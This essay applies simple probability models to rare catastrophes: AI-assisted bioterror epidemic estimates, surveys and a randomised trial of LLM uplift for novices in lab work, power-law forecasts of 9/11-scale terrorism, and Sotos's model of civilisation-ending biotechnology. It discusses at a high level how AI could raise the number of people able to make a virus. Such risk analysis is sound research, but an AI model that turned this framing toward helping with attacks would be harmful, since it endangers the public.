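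Past attempts also suggest that the chosen rates may be too high. At a rate of 0.03 per million per year, twenty million graduates would make about 18 attempts in 30 years, if those without the ability tried as often as those with it. The database Righetti used contains about two graduates who might plausibly have pursued an epidemic weapon.

Public records miss plots that people abandoned or that police never publicised, though. For ricin, a poison that would-be terrorists have often sought, some specialists told Righetti that the true number of American attempts was more than thirty times the official count. People may also have avoided viruses because they were too difficult, in which case past behaviour is a poor guide to what would happen once AI made them easier. Attempts could come in waves if heavy news coverage of a new virus gave several people the idea at once.

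The absence of an attack so far can't settle this. If the yearly chance of such an epidemic were 0.15%, there would be a 96% chance of seeing none in thirty years. If the yearly chance were ten times lower, the chance of seeing none would be nearly 100%, which is too close to 96% for us to tell the two rates apart.

Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Their median estimate of the yearly chance was 0.1% without AI help (median 90% range 0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% with it (0.1% to 3.3%). The specialists' median estimate of the number of capable people rose only from 75,000 to 350,000 with AI help. Three reviewers thought that raising the attempt rates at all was too speculative.

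These medians agree with Righetti's, but that is weaker support than it looks because the reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates and reasoning. Individual reviewers disagreed much more than the medians suggest, and some of their 90% ranges didn't overlap. The median reviewer's range for N covered about one order of magnitude, but the range for the chance of an epidemic covered two, so much of the uncertainty comes from the steps after estimating how many people are capable.

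### What a larger survey found

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed a larger group for the Forecasting Research Institute. The 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters gave their forecasts without seeing Righetti's figures. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI passed various tests. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

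Most respondents expected AI to reach that level after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study.

The survey also covered a case in which AI enables half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. The median expert's forecast for this case was 1.25% a year. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. These measures would remove about nine tenths of the increase due to AI and lower the probability over ten years from 12% to 4%.

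The experts' 1.25% estimate is surprisingly low given how many capable people the question implies. Righetti thinks that about 1% of science graduates can make a virus now, so 50% would be fifty times as many, yet the experts' risk estimate rose only about fourfold. Saturation can't explain this, because the yearly chance is only around 1%. The experts may have thought that most of the newcomers would never try, or that much of the existing risk comes from accidents and governments, which novices' skills don't affect.

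### Testing novices in a laboratory

The best direct evidence on AI help comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus, without teaching them how. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the safety filters turned off.

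Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference could easily be chance. The participants with AI got further through the intermediate steps, and when Hong and colleagues pooled the results across tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a slight hindrance or a substantial help. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

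The trial had so few successes that it can't quite exclude the ten-point rise in Righetti's scenario. The upper end of the 95% range for the main result is 2.62 times the internet group's rate, which would mean about 17% succeeding instead of 6.6%. The trial also measured only laboratory skill, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and didn't need to hide what they were doing.

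If AI helped only novices, even the upper end would change Righetti's starting estimate only slightly. Making novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 0.17%, and making them 2.62 times as likely would raise it to 0.21%. Doubling the success rate of PhDs would raise it from 0.15% to 0.27%, because they account for most of the risk in the starting estimate. No published laboratory trial seems to have tested AI help for trained biologists.

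AI helps novices much more with work on a computer than with work in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without scientific backgrounds answered biology questions over two months, and 47 people who could program attempted longer computer-based tasks. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it. The gap between these results and those of the laboratory trial suggests that a lack of practical skill, as well as of knowledge, still holds novices back a good deal. But the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and today's are considerably more capable.

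Before the laboratory results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters the most accurate, at 8% and 16%. Forecasters had earlier underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a written test, but here they overestimated how much it would help novices in the lab. Since they erred in both directions on questions with checkable answers, their estimates of how often people would attempt an attack deserve at least as much caution.

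The same forecasters gave a median chance of 0.3% that people would cause a large outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident. A quarter of them put it at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more. They made these forecasts after o3 had passed the test that, in the earlier survey, raised the median expert's forecast to 1.5%. Some forecasters may not have known about the result, or may have decided that test scores are weak evidence about real attacks.

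The median fell only to 0.2% after people learned the trial's results. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Their estimates also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts by then, so some may have followed the group.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what a later trial with better models would imply. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecast for the chance of a large outbreak would be 0.7%. If 50% succeeded with AI, it would be 1.3%. A tenfold rise in novices' success, from 5% to 50%, would make an outbreak only about four times as likely. The forecasters did not expect such a large rise soon. Their median prediction was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

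Further trials could improve the estimate of N by testing whether those predictions are too low, but they can't measure how many capable people would want to cause an epidemic. Righetti suggests that governments may be better placed to narrow down that number, because they have information about plots that never became public.

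## The number of terrorist attacks and the chance of another 9/11

Righetti had to guess how often people would attempt biological attacks, because there have been so few. Terrorist attacks of all kinds happen thousands of times a year, and databases record how many people each one killed. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used one of these databases to estimate the chance of an attack as deadly as the one on New York on 11 September 2001. Here N, the number of attacks, is large, and p, the chance that any one of them is that deadly, is tiny because nearly all attacks kill far fewer people.

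Here N is the number of deadly attacks, and p is the chance that any given attack kills at least 2,749 people, the reported toll in New York. A smaller attack counts as a failure, even if it achieved everything the attackers wanted.

### Estimating a rare event from common ones

Clauset and Woodard used a record of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. Only 9/11 killed as many as 2,749 people, and one case is too few to estimate a rate well. They therefore set 9/11 aside and estimated the chance of an attack that large from the sizes of all the others.

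Death tolls from terrorist attacks have a heavy-tailed distribution, which means that most attacks kill few people but extremely deadly ones are much more common than they would be under a bell curve. The second-deadliest attack in the record, the 2007 truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500 people, less than a fifth of the number killed in New York on 9/11.

From ten deaths upwards, the sizes roughly follow a power law: each time the number of deaths rises by some factor, the number of attacks at least that deadly falls by a constant factor. On the best-fitting curve, attacks that kill at least 100 people are about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least ten, and attacks that kill at least 1,000 are 25 times rarer again. If an attack kills at least ten people, the chance that it kills at least x is

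(x/10)^(−1.4).

For x = 2,749, the chance that an attack with at least ten deaths is that large is about one in 2,600. The record has 994 attacks with at least ten deaths, so the expected number of 9/11-sized attacks, λ, is 0.38. The probability of at least one in the 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.38), or 32%. Averaged over all 13,274 deadly attacks, the chance per attack, p, is about one in 35,000.

This calculation extends the curve far beyond the attacks used to fit it. Clauset and Woodard also ran it with two other curves, the log-normal and the stretched exponential. These fit the same attacks about as well but fall faster at very large sizes, so they give a lower probability of another 9/11.

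Clauset and Woodard also used a method called the bootstrap to allow for luck in the record. A computer draws attacks at random from the record until it has a new list of the same length, in which some attacks appear several times and others not at all. It then fits the curve to that list and calculates the chance of at least one 9/11-sized attack. They repeated this 10,000 times for each curve and averaged the results.

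| Curve | p, per deadly attack | Overall probability, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, starting point chosen afresh for each list | 1 in 29,000 | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Power law, from ten deaths | 1 in 37,000 | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Stretched exponential, from ten deaths | 1 in 64,000 | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Log-normal, from ten deaths | 1 in 111,000 | 11% | 6% to 17% |

Clauset and Woodard give 11–35% as their main result and conclude that 9/11 was not a statistical fluke. The true uncertainty is wider than that range, because some of their own checks gave higher figures. The result was 53% with the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), a larger record kept by the START research consortium at the University of Maryland, and 56% when they fitted a separate power law to each type of weapon. International attacks alone gave 48%, which can't be right if the figure for all attacks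 is 35%, because the total includes every international attack.

### Forecasts for ten years

Clauset and Woodard considered three possible numbers of deadly attacks per year for the decade from 2012 to 2021: 400, the average for 1998 to 2002; 2,000, the level in 2007; and a pessimistic 10,000. The table shows the chance of at least one 9/11-sized attack in the decade. The row for 1,000 attacks was calculated from their figures.

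| Deadly attacks per year | Power law | Stretched exponential | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 94% | 82% | 64% |
| 2,000 | 46% | 31% | 19% |
| 1,000 (calculated) | 27% | 17% | 10% |
| 400 | 12% | 7% | 4% |

Under the power law, a fivefold cut from 10,000 attacks a year to 2,000 halves the probability of another 9/11, and a further cut to 400 divides it by four. The first cut still lowers the probability by more percentage points, 48 compared with 34. Under the log-normal, p is only about a third as large, so the probability starts further below 100% and the cut from 10,000 to 2,000 reduces it by 70%.

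Cutting the attack rate tenfold, from 10,000 to 1,000, lowers the chance of at least one 9/11-sized attack in a decade from 94% to 27% under the power law, and from 64% to 10% under the log-normal. The 27% is derived from the power-law forecast for a rate of 2,000, which gives a 53.9% chance of no such attack. Halving the rate raises that chance to the square root of 0.539, or about 73%. The power-law drop is close to the largest, in percentage points, that a tenfold cut can produce, because the expected number of 9/11-sized attacks (λ) is about 2.9 before the cut.

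Even with 10,000 deadly attacks a year, a tenfold cut would still meaningfully lower the chance of another 9/11. Under the power law, the chance would still be 99% after a tenfold cut only if there had been about 150,000 deadly attacks a year before it.

Each smaller attack adds to the total harm. If the power law held at every size above ten deaths, attacks with at least 2,749 deaths would cause only about 11% of the expected deaths from attacks in that range. Cutting the number of attacks tenfold would also prevent nine tenths of the expected deaths from smaller attacks, even if so many attacks remained that another 9/11 was still almost certain.

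### Which attacks a cut would remove

These figures assume that a cut in attacks reduces every kind by the same proportion. Clauset and Woodard separated attacks by weapon and put the chance of a 9/11-sized attack over the 40 years at 37% for explosives and 0.9% for knives. Stopping every knife attack would hardly change the overall probability, even if it prevented many attacks.

The same is true of groups. Vision of Humanity's *2015 Global Terrorism Index Report* (2015) lists the twenty deadliest attacks of 2014 and attributes ten to Boko Haram in Nigeria and its neighbours and six to the Islamic State (ISIL) in Iraq and Syria. Hundreds of groups carry out attacks each year. START's *Global Terrorism Overview* (2020) counts 265 in 2019. If governments had eliminated nine in ten groups in 2014 but missed Boko Haram and ISIL, most of the deadliest attacks would still have happened.

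### What happened from 2012 to 2021

No attack in the forecast period killed 2,749 or more people. As of January 2024, 9/11 was still the deadliest terrorist attack since 1970, according to Statista.

The number of attacks recorded in the GTD rose sharply to a peak of nearly 17,000 in 2014, then fell to 8,473 in 2019 and 8,348 in 2020. These totals include attacks that killed nobody. Up to 2007, about 39% of the attacks in the GTD were deadly, and at that rate there would have been between 3,300 and 6,600 deadly attacks a year from 2014 to 2020. That range lies between Clauset and Woodard's middle and pessimistic scenarios. With 4,000 deadly attacks a year, their method would have given about a 71% chance of another 9/11 under the power law and 35% under the log-normal.

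This conversion is rough because databases define attacks differently. For about the same four decades, the GTD has nearly three times as many deadly attacks as the record that Clauset and Woodard mainly used, which mostly leaves out domestic attacks before 1998. The GTD lists nearly 17,000 attacks in 2014, but START, which compiles it, counted 13,463 under a stricter definition for the US government, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Reports on International Terrorism*.

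N and p also depend on the rules for separating attacks. Under the GTD's rules, four truck bombs that explode almost simultaneously in different parts of a city are four attacks. Clauset and Woodard's record counts the coordinated truck bombings in Sinjar as one. Counting such bombings separately raises N and lowers p.

In Vision of Humanity's list for 2014, the deadliest attack is ISIL's killing of 670 prisoners at Badush, near Mosul, and the second deadliest is an attack on Yazidi civilians in Sinjar that killed at least 500. The list omits ISIL's massacre of about 1,700 unarmed Iraqi cadets near Camp Speicher two days after Badush, which would have ranked first by a wide margin. In 2019, the deadliest attacks were the Easter bombings in Sri Lanka, which killed more than 250 people.

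One decade without another 9/11 is weak evidence about p. With 4,000 deadly attacks a year, the chance of such a decade is 29% under the power law and 65% under the log-normal, so the outcome favours the log-normal by only about two to one. With 2,000 a year, the ratio is 1.5 to one. At 2,000 a year, it would take five decades without a 9/11-sized attack for the chance of that outcome under the power law to fall below 5%, and terrorism would probably have changed a good deal by then.

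Attacks somewhat smaller than 9/11 are a better test of the power law, because there are more of them. START's *Country Reports on Terrorism* counts 20 attacks that killed more than 100 people in 2014, 14 in 2015, and ten each in 2016 and 2017. Under the power law, about one in ten such attacks should kill at least 500 people, so there should have been about two in 2014. There were two, or three if Camp Speicher is included.

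### Whether the largest attacks follow the same curve

The journal that published the forecasts also printed six comments, each titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. Several dispute the use of ordinary attacks to estimate the chance of an extraordinary one.

Reich and Porter (2013) compare terrorism to rainfall. In the southern United States, ordinary rain comes from thunderstorms but most extreme rain comes from tropical storms, so data on thunderstorms may be a poor guide to the worst floods. They fitted a more flexible curve that includes the power law as a special case. It gave a 9% chance of a 9/11-sized attack over the 40 years when fitted to the 853 attacks with more than ten deaths, 1% when fitted to the 102 with more than 50, and practically zero when fitted to the 33 with more than 100.

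Mohler (2013) found a similar bend in the data on explosives. The 40 to 50 deadliest bombings did not follow the curve that fitted the rest. A power law with a separate slope for attacks above 80 deaths reduced the estimated chance of a 9/11-sized bombing from 37% to about 4%. The statistical evidence for the bend was modest, and Mohler chose the 80-death cutoff by eye. A power law also has no upper limit, so it gives some chance of an attack of any size. Mohler asked whether some weapons, such as knives or guns, could ever kill 10,000 people in one attack.

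Clauset and Woodard answer in their *Rejoinder* (2013) that flexible curves can fit chance patterns in the data, especially when only a few dozen attacks remain. They also prefer the power law because researchers have proposed ways terrorism could produce it, which they say is not true of the alternatives. But they accept that statistics has no clear rule for choosing between curves that start at different sizes, because each starting point leaves a different amount of data.

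Later attacks count against Reich and Porter's lowest estimate. According to their central fit to the 33 largest attacks, an attack that kills more than 100 people has about a one-in-600 chance of killing 670 or more. There were 54 attacks with more than 100 deaths from 2014 to 2017. On that fit, the chance that at least one would be as deadly as Badush was only about 8%, and the chance that one would be as deadly as Camp Speicher was less than one in a billion. The power law, by contrast, predicts about four attacks as deadly as Badush in those years and one as deadly as Camp Speicher. However, Reich and Porter had so few attacks to fit that their margin of error includes curves on which an attack as deadly as Badush would not be very surprising.

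The intervals around the estimates may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the bootstrap on artificial data for which they knew the true probability. Intervals that should have contained it 90% of the time did so at roughly that rate in four of the six tests, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two.

### Independence and a changing world

Clauset and Woodard treat the size of each attack as an independent draw from a distribution that stays the same over time. They argue that the power law's good fit justifies this assumption. Schoenberg (2013) points out that the sizes could follow a power law whether or not the attacks were independent, so the fit is not evidence of independence. Schoenberg expects attacks to cluster, as earthquakes do, though perhaps less strongly.

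The formula can still hold when attacks cluster in time. If the sizes are independent, the chance of at least one 9/11-sized attack depends on how many attacks the decade contains, not on when they occur. But bursts of attacks make that number very hard to predict. In Clauset and Woodard's record, deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Mohler attributes most of the spread in the forecasts, from 4% to 94%, to uncertainty about the number of attacks rather than the choice of curve.

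The overall probability of another 9/11 is also lower when the number of attacks is unpredictable than when it is fixed at the same average. The three scenarios average about 4,100 attacks a year, and if the number were 4,100 every year, the power law would give about a 72% chance. If each scenario is equally likely, the chance is 51%. It is lower because most of the expected attacks are in the worst scenario, and once a 9/11-sized attack is nearly certain, further attacks add little to the probability.

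A change in p over time would be more serious. Gill (2013) doubts that the four decades form a single era. Home-grown terrorism in Western Europe declined sharply after groups such as the Provisional IRA and Baader-Meinhof disappeared, while Chechen terrorism emerged only after the Soviet Union collapsed. A distribution that combines all these campaigns may not describe the next one. The deadliest attacks of 2014 were concentrated in two groups, which supports this objection because it suggests that p depends heavily on which groups are active.

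White (2013) uses the assassinations of American presidents to illustrate the danger of extrapolating. Three of the ten presidents between 1865 and 1901 were assassinated. Anybody who projected that rate forward in 1902 would have expected about five assassinations in the twentieth century, but there was only one.

Clauset and Woodard agree that it would be foolish to take independence and stability literally, particularly for individual conflicts or over very long periods, but they argue that local differences may average out across the world. In the rejoinder, they add that their method does not require independence and that a more detailed model could include correlations between attacks. They also find it puzzling that such varied conflicts produce such a smooth distribution of sizes, and think this regularity makes large attacks more predictable than people assume. The regularity supports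 using past attacks to estimate p for the world as a whole over several decades, but it is less useful for forecasting a particular decade, when one or two new groups could change both N and p.

The record also contains only attacks that took place, so p already reflects past efforts to stop or limit them. If police had a tenth as many attacks to deal with, they might have more time to prevent the largest ones, which would lower p as well. If governments responded by cutting counterterrorism budgets, p might rise, and the tenfold drop in attacks would reduce the risk of another 9/11 by less than the table implies.

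## Biotechnology that many people could use to end civilisation

Sotos considers attacks that, unlike another 9/11, would end civilisation, and asks how long a civilisation can last once biotechnology gives many people the means to carry one out.

The question comes from the search for life on other planets. Astronomers use the Drake equation to estimate how many civilisations in our galaxy we could hear from. It multiplies several factors, including how long such a civilisation lasts. If most don't last long, that would help to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of anyone else in a galaxy with so many stars.

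Here N, which Sotos calls E, is the number of people, groups or states able to end civilisation. Each has the same probability P of doing so in any one year, so over y years the probability p used in earlier sections is about P × y.

### The model

For civilisation to survive y years, all E actors must fail in every one of those years, which makes E × y failures in a row:

chance of surviving y years = (1 − P)^(Ey).

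The median survival time is the time by which half of all such civilisations would have ended. Setting the expression to one half, and using the same small-p approximation as before, gives EPy = ln 2, or about 0.7. So

median survival ≈ 0.7/(EP).

To estimate E, Sotos used PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and found about 180,000 people who had written frequently about genetic techniques. There is no comparable count for P, which depends on how many of these people would want to end civilisation and how good they would be at it. Sotos concludes that our civilisation's median survival time is decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about psychology and society. With 180,000 people, a median of 30 years implies a P of about one in 8 million, and a median of 300 years implies about one in 77 million.

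Even those small chances may be much too high. Righetti's central estimate is that a capable person with AI help has a one-in-93-million chance per year of causing an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people, and ending civilisation is far harder. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* extends a power law fitted to past chemical and biological attacks. It assumes one attack a year and gives each about a one-in-70,000 chance of killing more than five billion people. If that many deaths would end civilisation, P is about one in 13 billion for 180,000 actors, and median survival is roughly 50,000 years. This method is at least as unreliable as the forecasts of another 9/11, because it extrapolates much further beyond the data and past attacks can't reflect what newer biotechnology makes possible.

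The calculations below use a pessimistic P of one in ten million to illustrate how the model behaves.

### A hundred years and a thousand years

With 180,000 actors and a P of one in ten million, the expected number of successes is 0.018 a year.

| Time horizon | Chance that civilisation ends | Chance after a tenfold cut in E | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.8% | 0.2% | 1.6 |
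| 10 years | 16% | 1.8% | 15 |
| 100 years | 83% | 16% | 67 |
| 1,000 years | practically 100% | 83% | 17 |
| 10,000 years | practically 100% | practically 100% | practically 0 |

Over a century, the tenfold cut lowers the chance that at least one attacker succeeds by almost as many percentage points as any tenfold cut can. Over ten thousand years it barely changes that chance, even though it raises median survival tenfold, from about 39 years to about 390.

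Both results are correct. The probability over ten thousand years measures only whether civilisation ends within that time, so it doesn't distinguish an end in year 40 from an end in year 900. That difference would matter to anyone alive in the centuries between. Over the next thousand years, civilisation would last an average of 56 years without the cut and 464 years with it, although it would probably end within the thousand years in either case.

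A cut in E only postpones the end if E and P stay constant afterwards. Sotos calculates that after 80 times the median survival time, one civilisation in 10^24 would remain, because 80 halvings divide the number of survivors by about 10^24. Cutting E tenfold makes the median survival time ten times as long, but half of the remaining civilisations would still end in each such period.

Postponement is worth much more if the danger eventually passes. Suppose that defences that make such an attack impossible take 50 years to build. The time horizon is then 50 years, however long civilisation lasts afterwards. The chance that civilisation ends in that time is 59% with 180,000 actors and 9% with 18,000, so the cut raises the chance of lasting indefinitely from 41% to 91%. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Esvelt (2022), a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues for slowing the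 spread of dangerous biological knowledge because he thinks delay can give people time to build systems that detect new pandemics and prevent nearly all infections.

### If it takes many attacks

Cooper (2013), in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, had already suggested that biotechnology explains why we see no signs of other civilisations in the galaxy. Cooper argues that any species advanced enough for space travel will almost immediately use its computers to work out its own genetics, and will destroy itself when somebody designs a pathogen that kills everyone. Cooper's mathematical model, however, requires many attacks to cause extinction, whereas one is enough in Sotos's.

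A tenfold cut reduces the risk far more if civilisation can survive several successful attacks. Suppose it could survive nine but not a tenth. With the same inputs as before, the average number of successes in a thousand years is 18, and the chance of at least ten is 98.5%. A tenfold cut lowers the average to 1.8 and the chance of at least ten to about one in 50,000. If one success is enough to end civilisation, the same cut still leaves an 83% chance of disaster.

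The cut makes a much bigger difference in the first case because ten successes are very unlikely when the average is 1.8, whereas one success is likely. The gap would widen further if the population regrew between attacks. Ten attacks spread over a thousand years might then never add up to extinction, and the attackers would have to succeed several times in quick succession. But nobody knows how many attacks civilisation could withstand, and averaging over the possibilities makes the effect of a cut smaller than in this example. Each attack would also be a catastrophe in itself, and much of the total harm would be the sum of the harm from each attack.

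### Unequal attackers and shared doubt

Sotos gives every actor the same P but says that any spread around the average would only make survival less likely. This is true if the actors differ from one another, but not if the spread comes from uncertainty about how dangerous they all are.

If two independent actors each have a 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 9.75%. This is just under the sum of their chances, 10%, because there is a 0.25% chance that both succeed. If one actor instead has a 10% chance and the other has none, they cannot both succeed, so the probability that at least one does is the full 10%. Making independent actors' chances less equal, with the same average, raises the probability that at least one succeeds because their successes overlap less.

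The statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a more general result in 1956. *Remembering Wassily Hoeffding* (2009) explains that, for a fixed average chance of success, the number of successes is most spread out when every actor has the same chance. When the chances are unequal, the number stays closer to its average, so it is less likely that every actor fails.

Shared uncertainty has the opposite effect. The table compares three groups of actors whose average p is 0.05.

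| Chances of success | Overall probability with 100 actors | With 10 actors |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody has p = 0.05 | 99.4% | 40% |
| Half have p = 0 and half have p = 0.1 | 99.5% | 41% |
| Even chance that everybody has p = 0 or that everybody has p = 0.1 | 50% | 33% |

In the last row, the attack may be impossible (p = 0), in which case all hundred attackers fail. If it is possible (p = 0.1), at least one is almost certain to succeed. However, that would also be true at p = 0.05, so raising everyone's p from 0.05 to 0.1 adds only about half a percentage point to the overall probability, while lowering it to zero removes all 99.4 points. Averaging the overall probabilities for the two cases therefore gives a much lower figure than using the average p.

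Shared uncertainty also weakens the effect of a tenfold cut in the number of attackers when there are many of them. Cutting the number from 100 to ten lowers the overall probability by 59 percentage points if every attacker is known to have p = 0.05, but by only 17 points under shared uncertainty. This is because half the time no attacker could have succeeded anyway, and the rest of the time there is still a 65% chance that at least one of the remaining ten succeeds.

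In Sotos's model, how the risk is divided among actors barely affects the overall probability. Even if one actor posed the whole risk, with a 1.8% chance each year, the 100-year figure would rise only from 83.5% to 83.7%. But reducing the number of other actors would then not reduce the risk. Uncertainty about P that applies to all actors matters much more. If there is an even chance that P is zero or one in five million for everyone, the average is still one in ten million, but the chance that civilisation ends within a century falls from 83% to 49%, and it never exceeds 50% over any longer period.

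P is probably uncertain by several powers of ten. Suppose it is equally likely to be one in 100,000, one in a million, one in ten million, one in 100 million or one in a billion. With E at 180,000 actors, the 100-year risk is then 60%. A tenfold cut in E lowers it to 40%, and another lowers it to 20%. When P is this uncertain, a tenfold cut in E has a similar expected benefit across a wide range of starting values, because at each one some plausible value of P accounts for most of the reduction in risk.

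### The silence of the galaxy

The same mathematics weakens the astronomical argument for Sotos's and Cooper's theories. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) gives an example in which the chance that a civilisation arises at a star is the product of nine unknown factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If every factor is set to its average of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion per star, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars would contain 100 civilisations on average and would almost never be empty. But the nine factors are the same for every star, and allowing for this shared uncertainty gives about a one-in-five chance that the galaxy is empty.

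The effect is larger with more realistic inputs. According to Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018), a standard calculation using the best estimate for each factor gives a chance of less than one in a million billion billion billion that we are alone in our galaxy. The paper's method raises that to one in three. If so, the silence needs no special explanation and is poor evidence that biotechnology destroys most civilisations.

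A related weakness of Sotos's figure of one survivor in 10^24 is that it holds only if every civilisation has the same E and P. If one in a million civilisations found a way to make this kind of attack impossible, about one in a million would survive it, rather than one in 10^24.

### Whether authors are capable actors

Authorship is a rough measure of ability. Papers on genetic techniques list statisticians and laboratory heads who may not have done an experiment for years. The papers often leave out skilled technicians, and many company scientists publish little.

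In testimony to the US Congress, *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, Esvelt (2021) estimated how many people could make a virus from published instructions. More than two million people worldwide had received doctorates in the life sciences or related fields over 30 years. Esvelt assumed that one in twenty had learned to grow mammalian cells, and that one in twenty of those had enough practice to make a virus. That leaves about 5,000 people, though Esvelt thought there might be as many again among technicians and students. A year later, Esvelt reached an estimate of about 30,000 by taking the number of American doctorates in virology, adding scientists in neighbouring fields, and scaling up to the world.

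If each capable actor had a one in ten million chance per year of ending civilisation (P), the 100-year risk would be 5% for 5,000 actors, 26% for 30,000 and 83% for 180,000. But P should change with the definition of a capable actor, because a stricter definition leaves out the people least likely to succeed and so raises the average P of those who remain. If the people left out posed no risk, the number of actors (E) multiplied by P stays the same, and so does the overall probability.

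All three counts also measure something much easier than ending civilisation. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* points out that knowledge alone may not be enough, because misusing it also takes money, time, equipment and practical skill. A hostile state could therefore do harm with information that a would-be terrorist couldn't use.

*Who Should We Fear More* (2020) models an attack as a series of steps, each of which a more powerful actor is more likely to complete. Power in the model follows a power law, so there are many weak actors and very few strong ones. The model suggests that if an attack happened, a strong actor would probably be responsible. However, if the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

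Suppose a million weak actors each have a 10% chance of completing any given step of an attack, ten strong actors each have a 90% chance, and all of them try. If the attack has ten steps, the expected number of successes is 0.0001 among the weak actors and 3.5 among the strong ones. If it has three steps, those numbers rise to 1,000 and about seven. Stopping nine in ten weak actors would barely reduce the expected number of successes in the ten-step attack. In the three-step attack it would remove nearly nine tenths of them, but about a hundred would remain, so at least one success would still be practically certain.

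Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that the hardest step in making such a weapon is testing how it spreads. A new organism's spread depends mostly on its environment, so its designer can't predict it from the organism's genes and would need slow, expensive testing in realistic conditions. Montague thinks this testing is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the earlier steps, and that advances in biotechnology or AI do little to make it easier. If so, only highly resourced actors who set out to do harm could produce such a weapon, and E would be closer to the number of states than to the number of biologists.

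Montague presents this as a correction to *Who Should We Fear More*, describing it as finding that weak actors pose most of the danger. But according to its abstract, *Who Should We Fear More* found nearly the opposite for attacks with many steps, and it agrees with Montague that the hardest step largely determines who can succeed.

Esvelt is more worried about weak actors, because scientists trying to prevent pandemics might do the hardest step for them by finding out which viruses would cause one and publishing the answer. Most terrorists could not discover this themselves. Montague's argument is strongest for entirely new weapons, while Esvelt is mainly concerned with viruses that already exist in nature, so both could be right about the cases they have in mind. Neither shows that 180,000 people could end civilisation, since even a severe pandemic might not do that.

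### When the numbers change

Sotos's formula keeps E and P constant for as long as civilisation lasts, whereas Esvelt expects P to change suddenly. In 2022, Esvelt wrote that it did not matter how many people had the skill and the desire to start a pandemic, because no public information would let them do so reliably. If researchers identified a suitable virus and published the finding, the yearly chance of a deliberate pandemic would jump from about zero to perhaps 1%, which Esvelt considers a conservative guess. The attack would become feasible for everybody at once, so the uncertainty about when, or whether, this happens is shared across attackers. Cutting the number of skilled people tenfold prevents nothing before such a finding is published, but it might be too late to do so afterwards.

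E changes too, and usually rises. Adding up the risk for each year accounts for this. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses the same formula, with a changing N, to estimate how soon one of many conspirators would reveal their secret.

If E starts at 180,000 and doubles every 20 years, with P still at one in ten million, median survival is about 24 years instead of 39. A tenfold cut in the starting number, to 18,000, raises median survival to 77 years if the doubling continues. That is about three times as long, compared with ten times if E were constant. E returns to 180,000 after 66 years. It could also grow much faster than this, since in Righetti's model AI help raises the number of people able to make a known virus from 89,000 to 981,000.

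### What defences do

Some defences reduce E by denying people the means to attack. Esvelt estimates that secure, universal screening of synthetic DNA orders could reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. If screening lowered E from 180,000 to 1,800, the chance that civilisation ends would fall from 83% to 1.8% over a century, and from practically 100% to 16% over a thousand years. But screening would probably stop the least capable people first, so the risk would fall by less than E does. If Montague is right, most of the people stopped could not have ended civilisation anyway. Montague would prefer that intelligence agencies look for the large research programmes that such a weapon would require.

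Other defences limit the damage after an attack. Esvelt recommends better protective equipment for essential workers, early detection of new diseases, and lamps that kill airborne viruses without harming people. If these worked, people who could start a pandemic could no longer end civilisation with one, so E would fall even if the number of skilled biologists kept growing.

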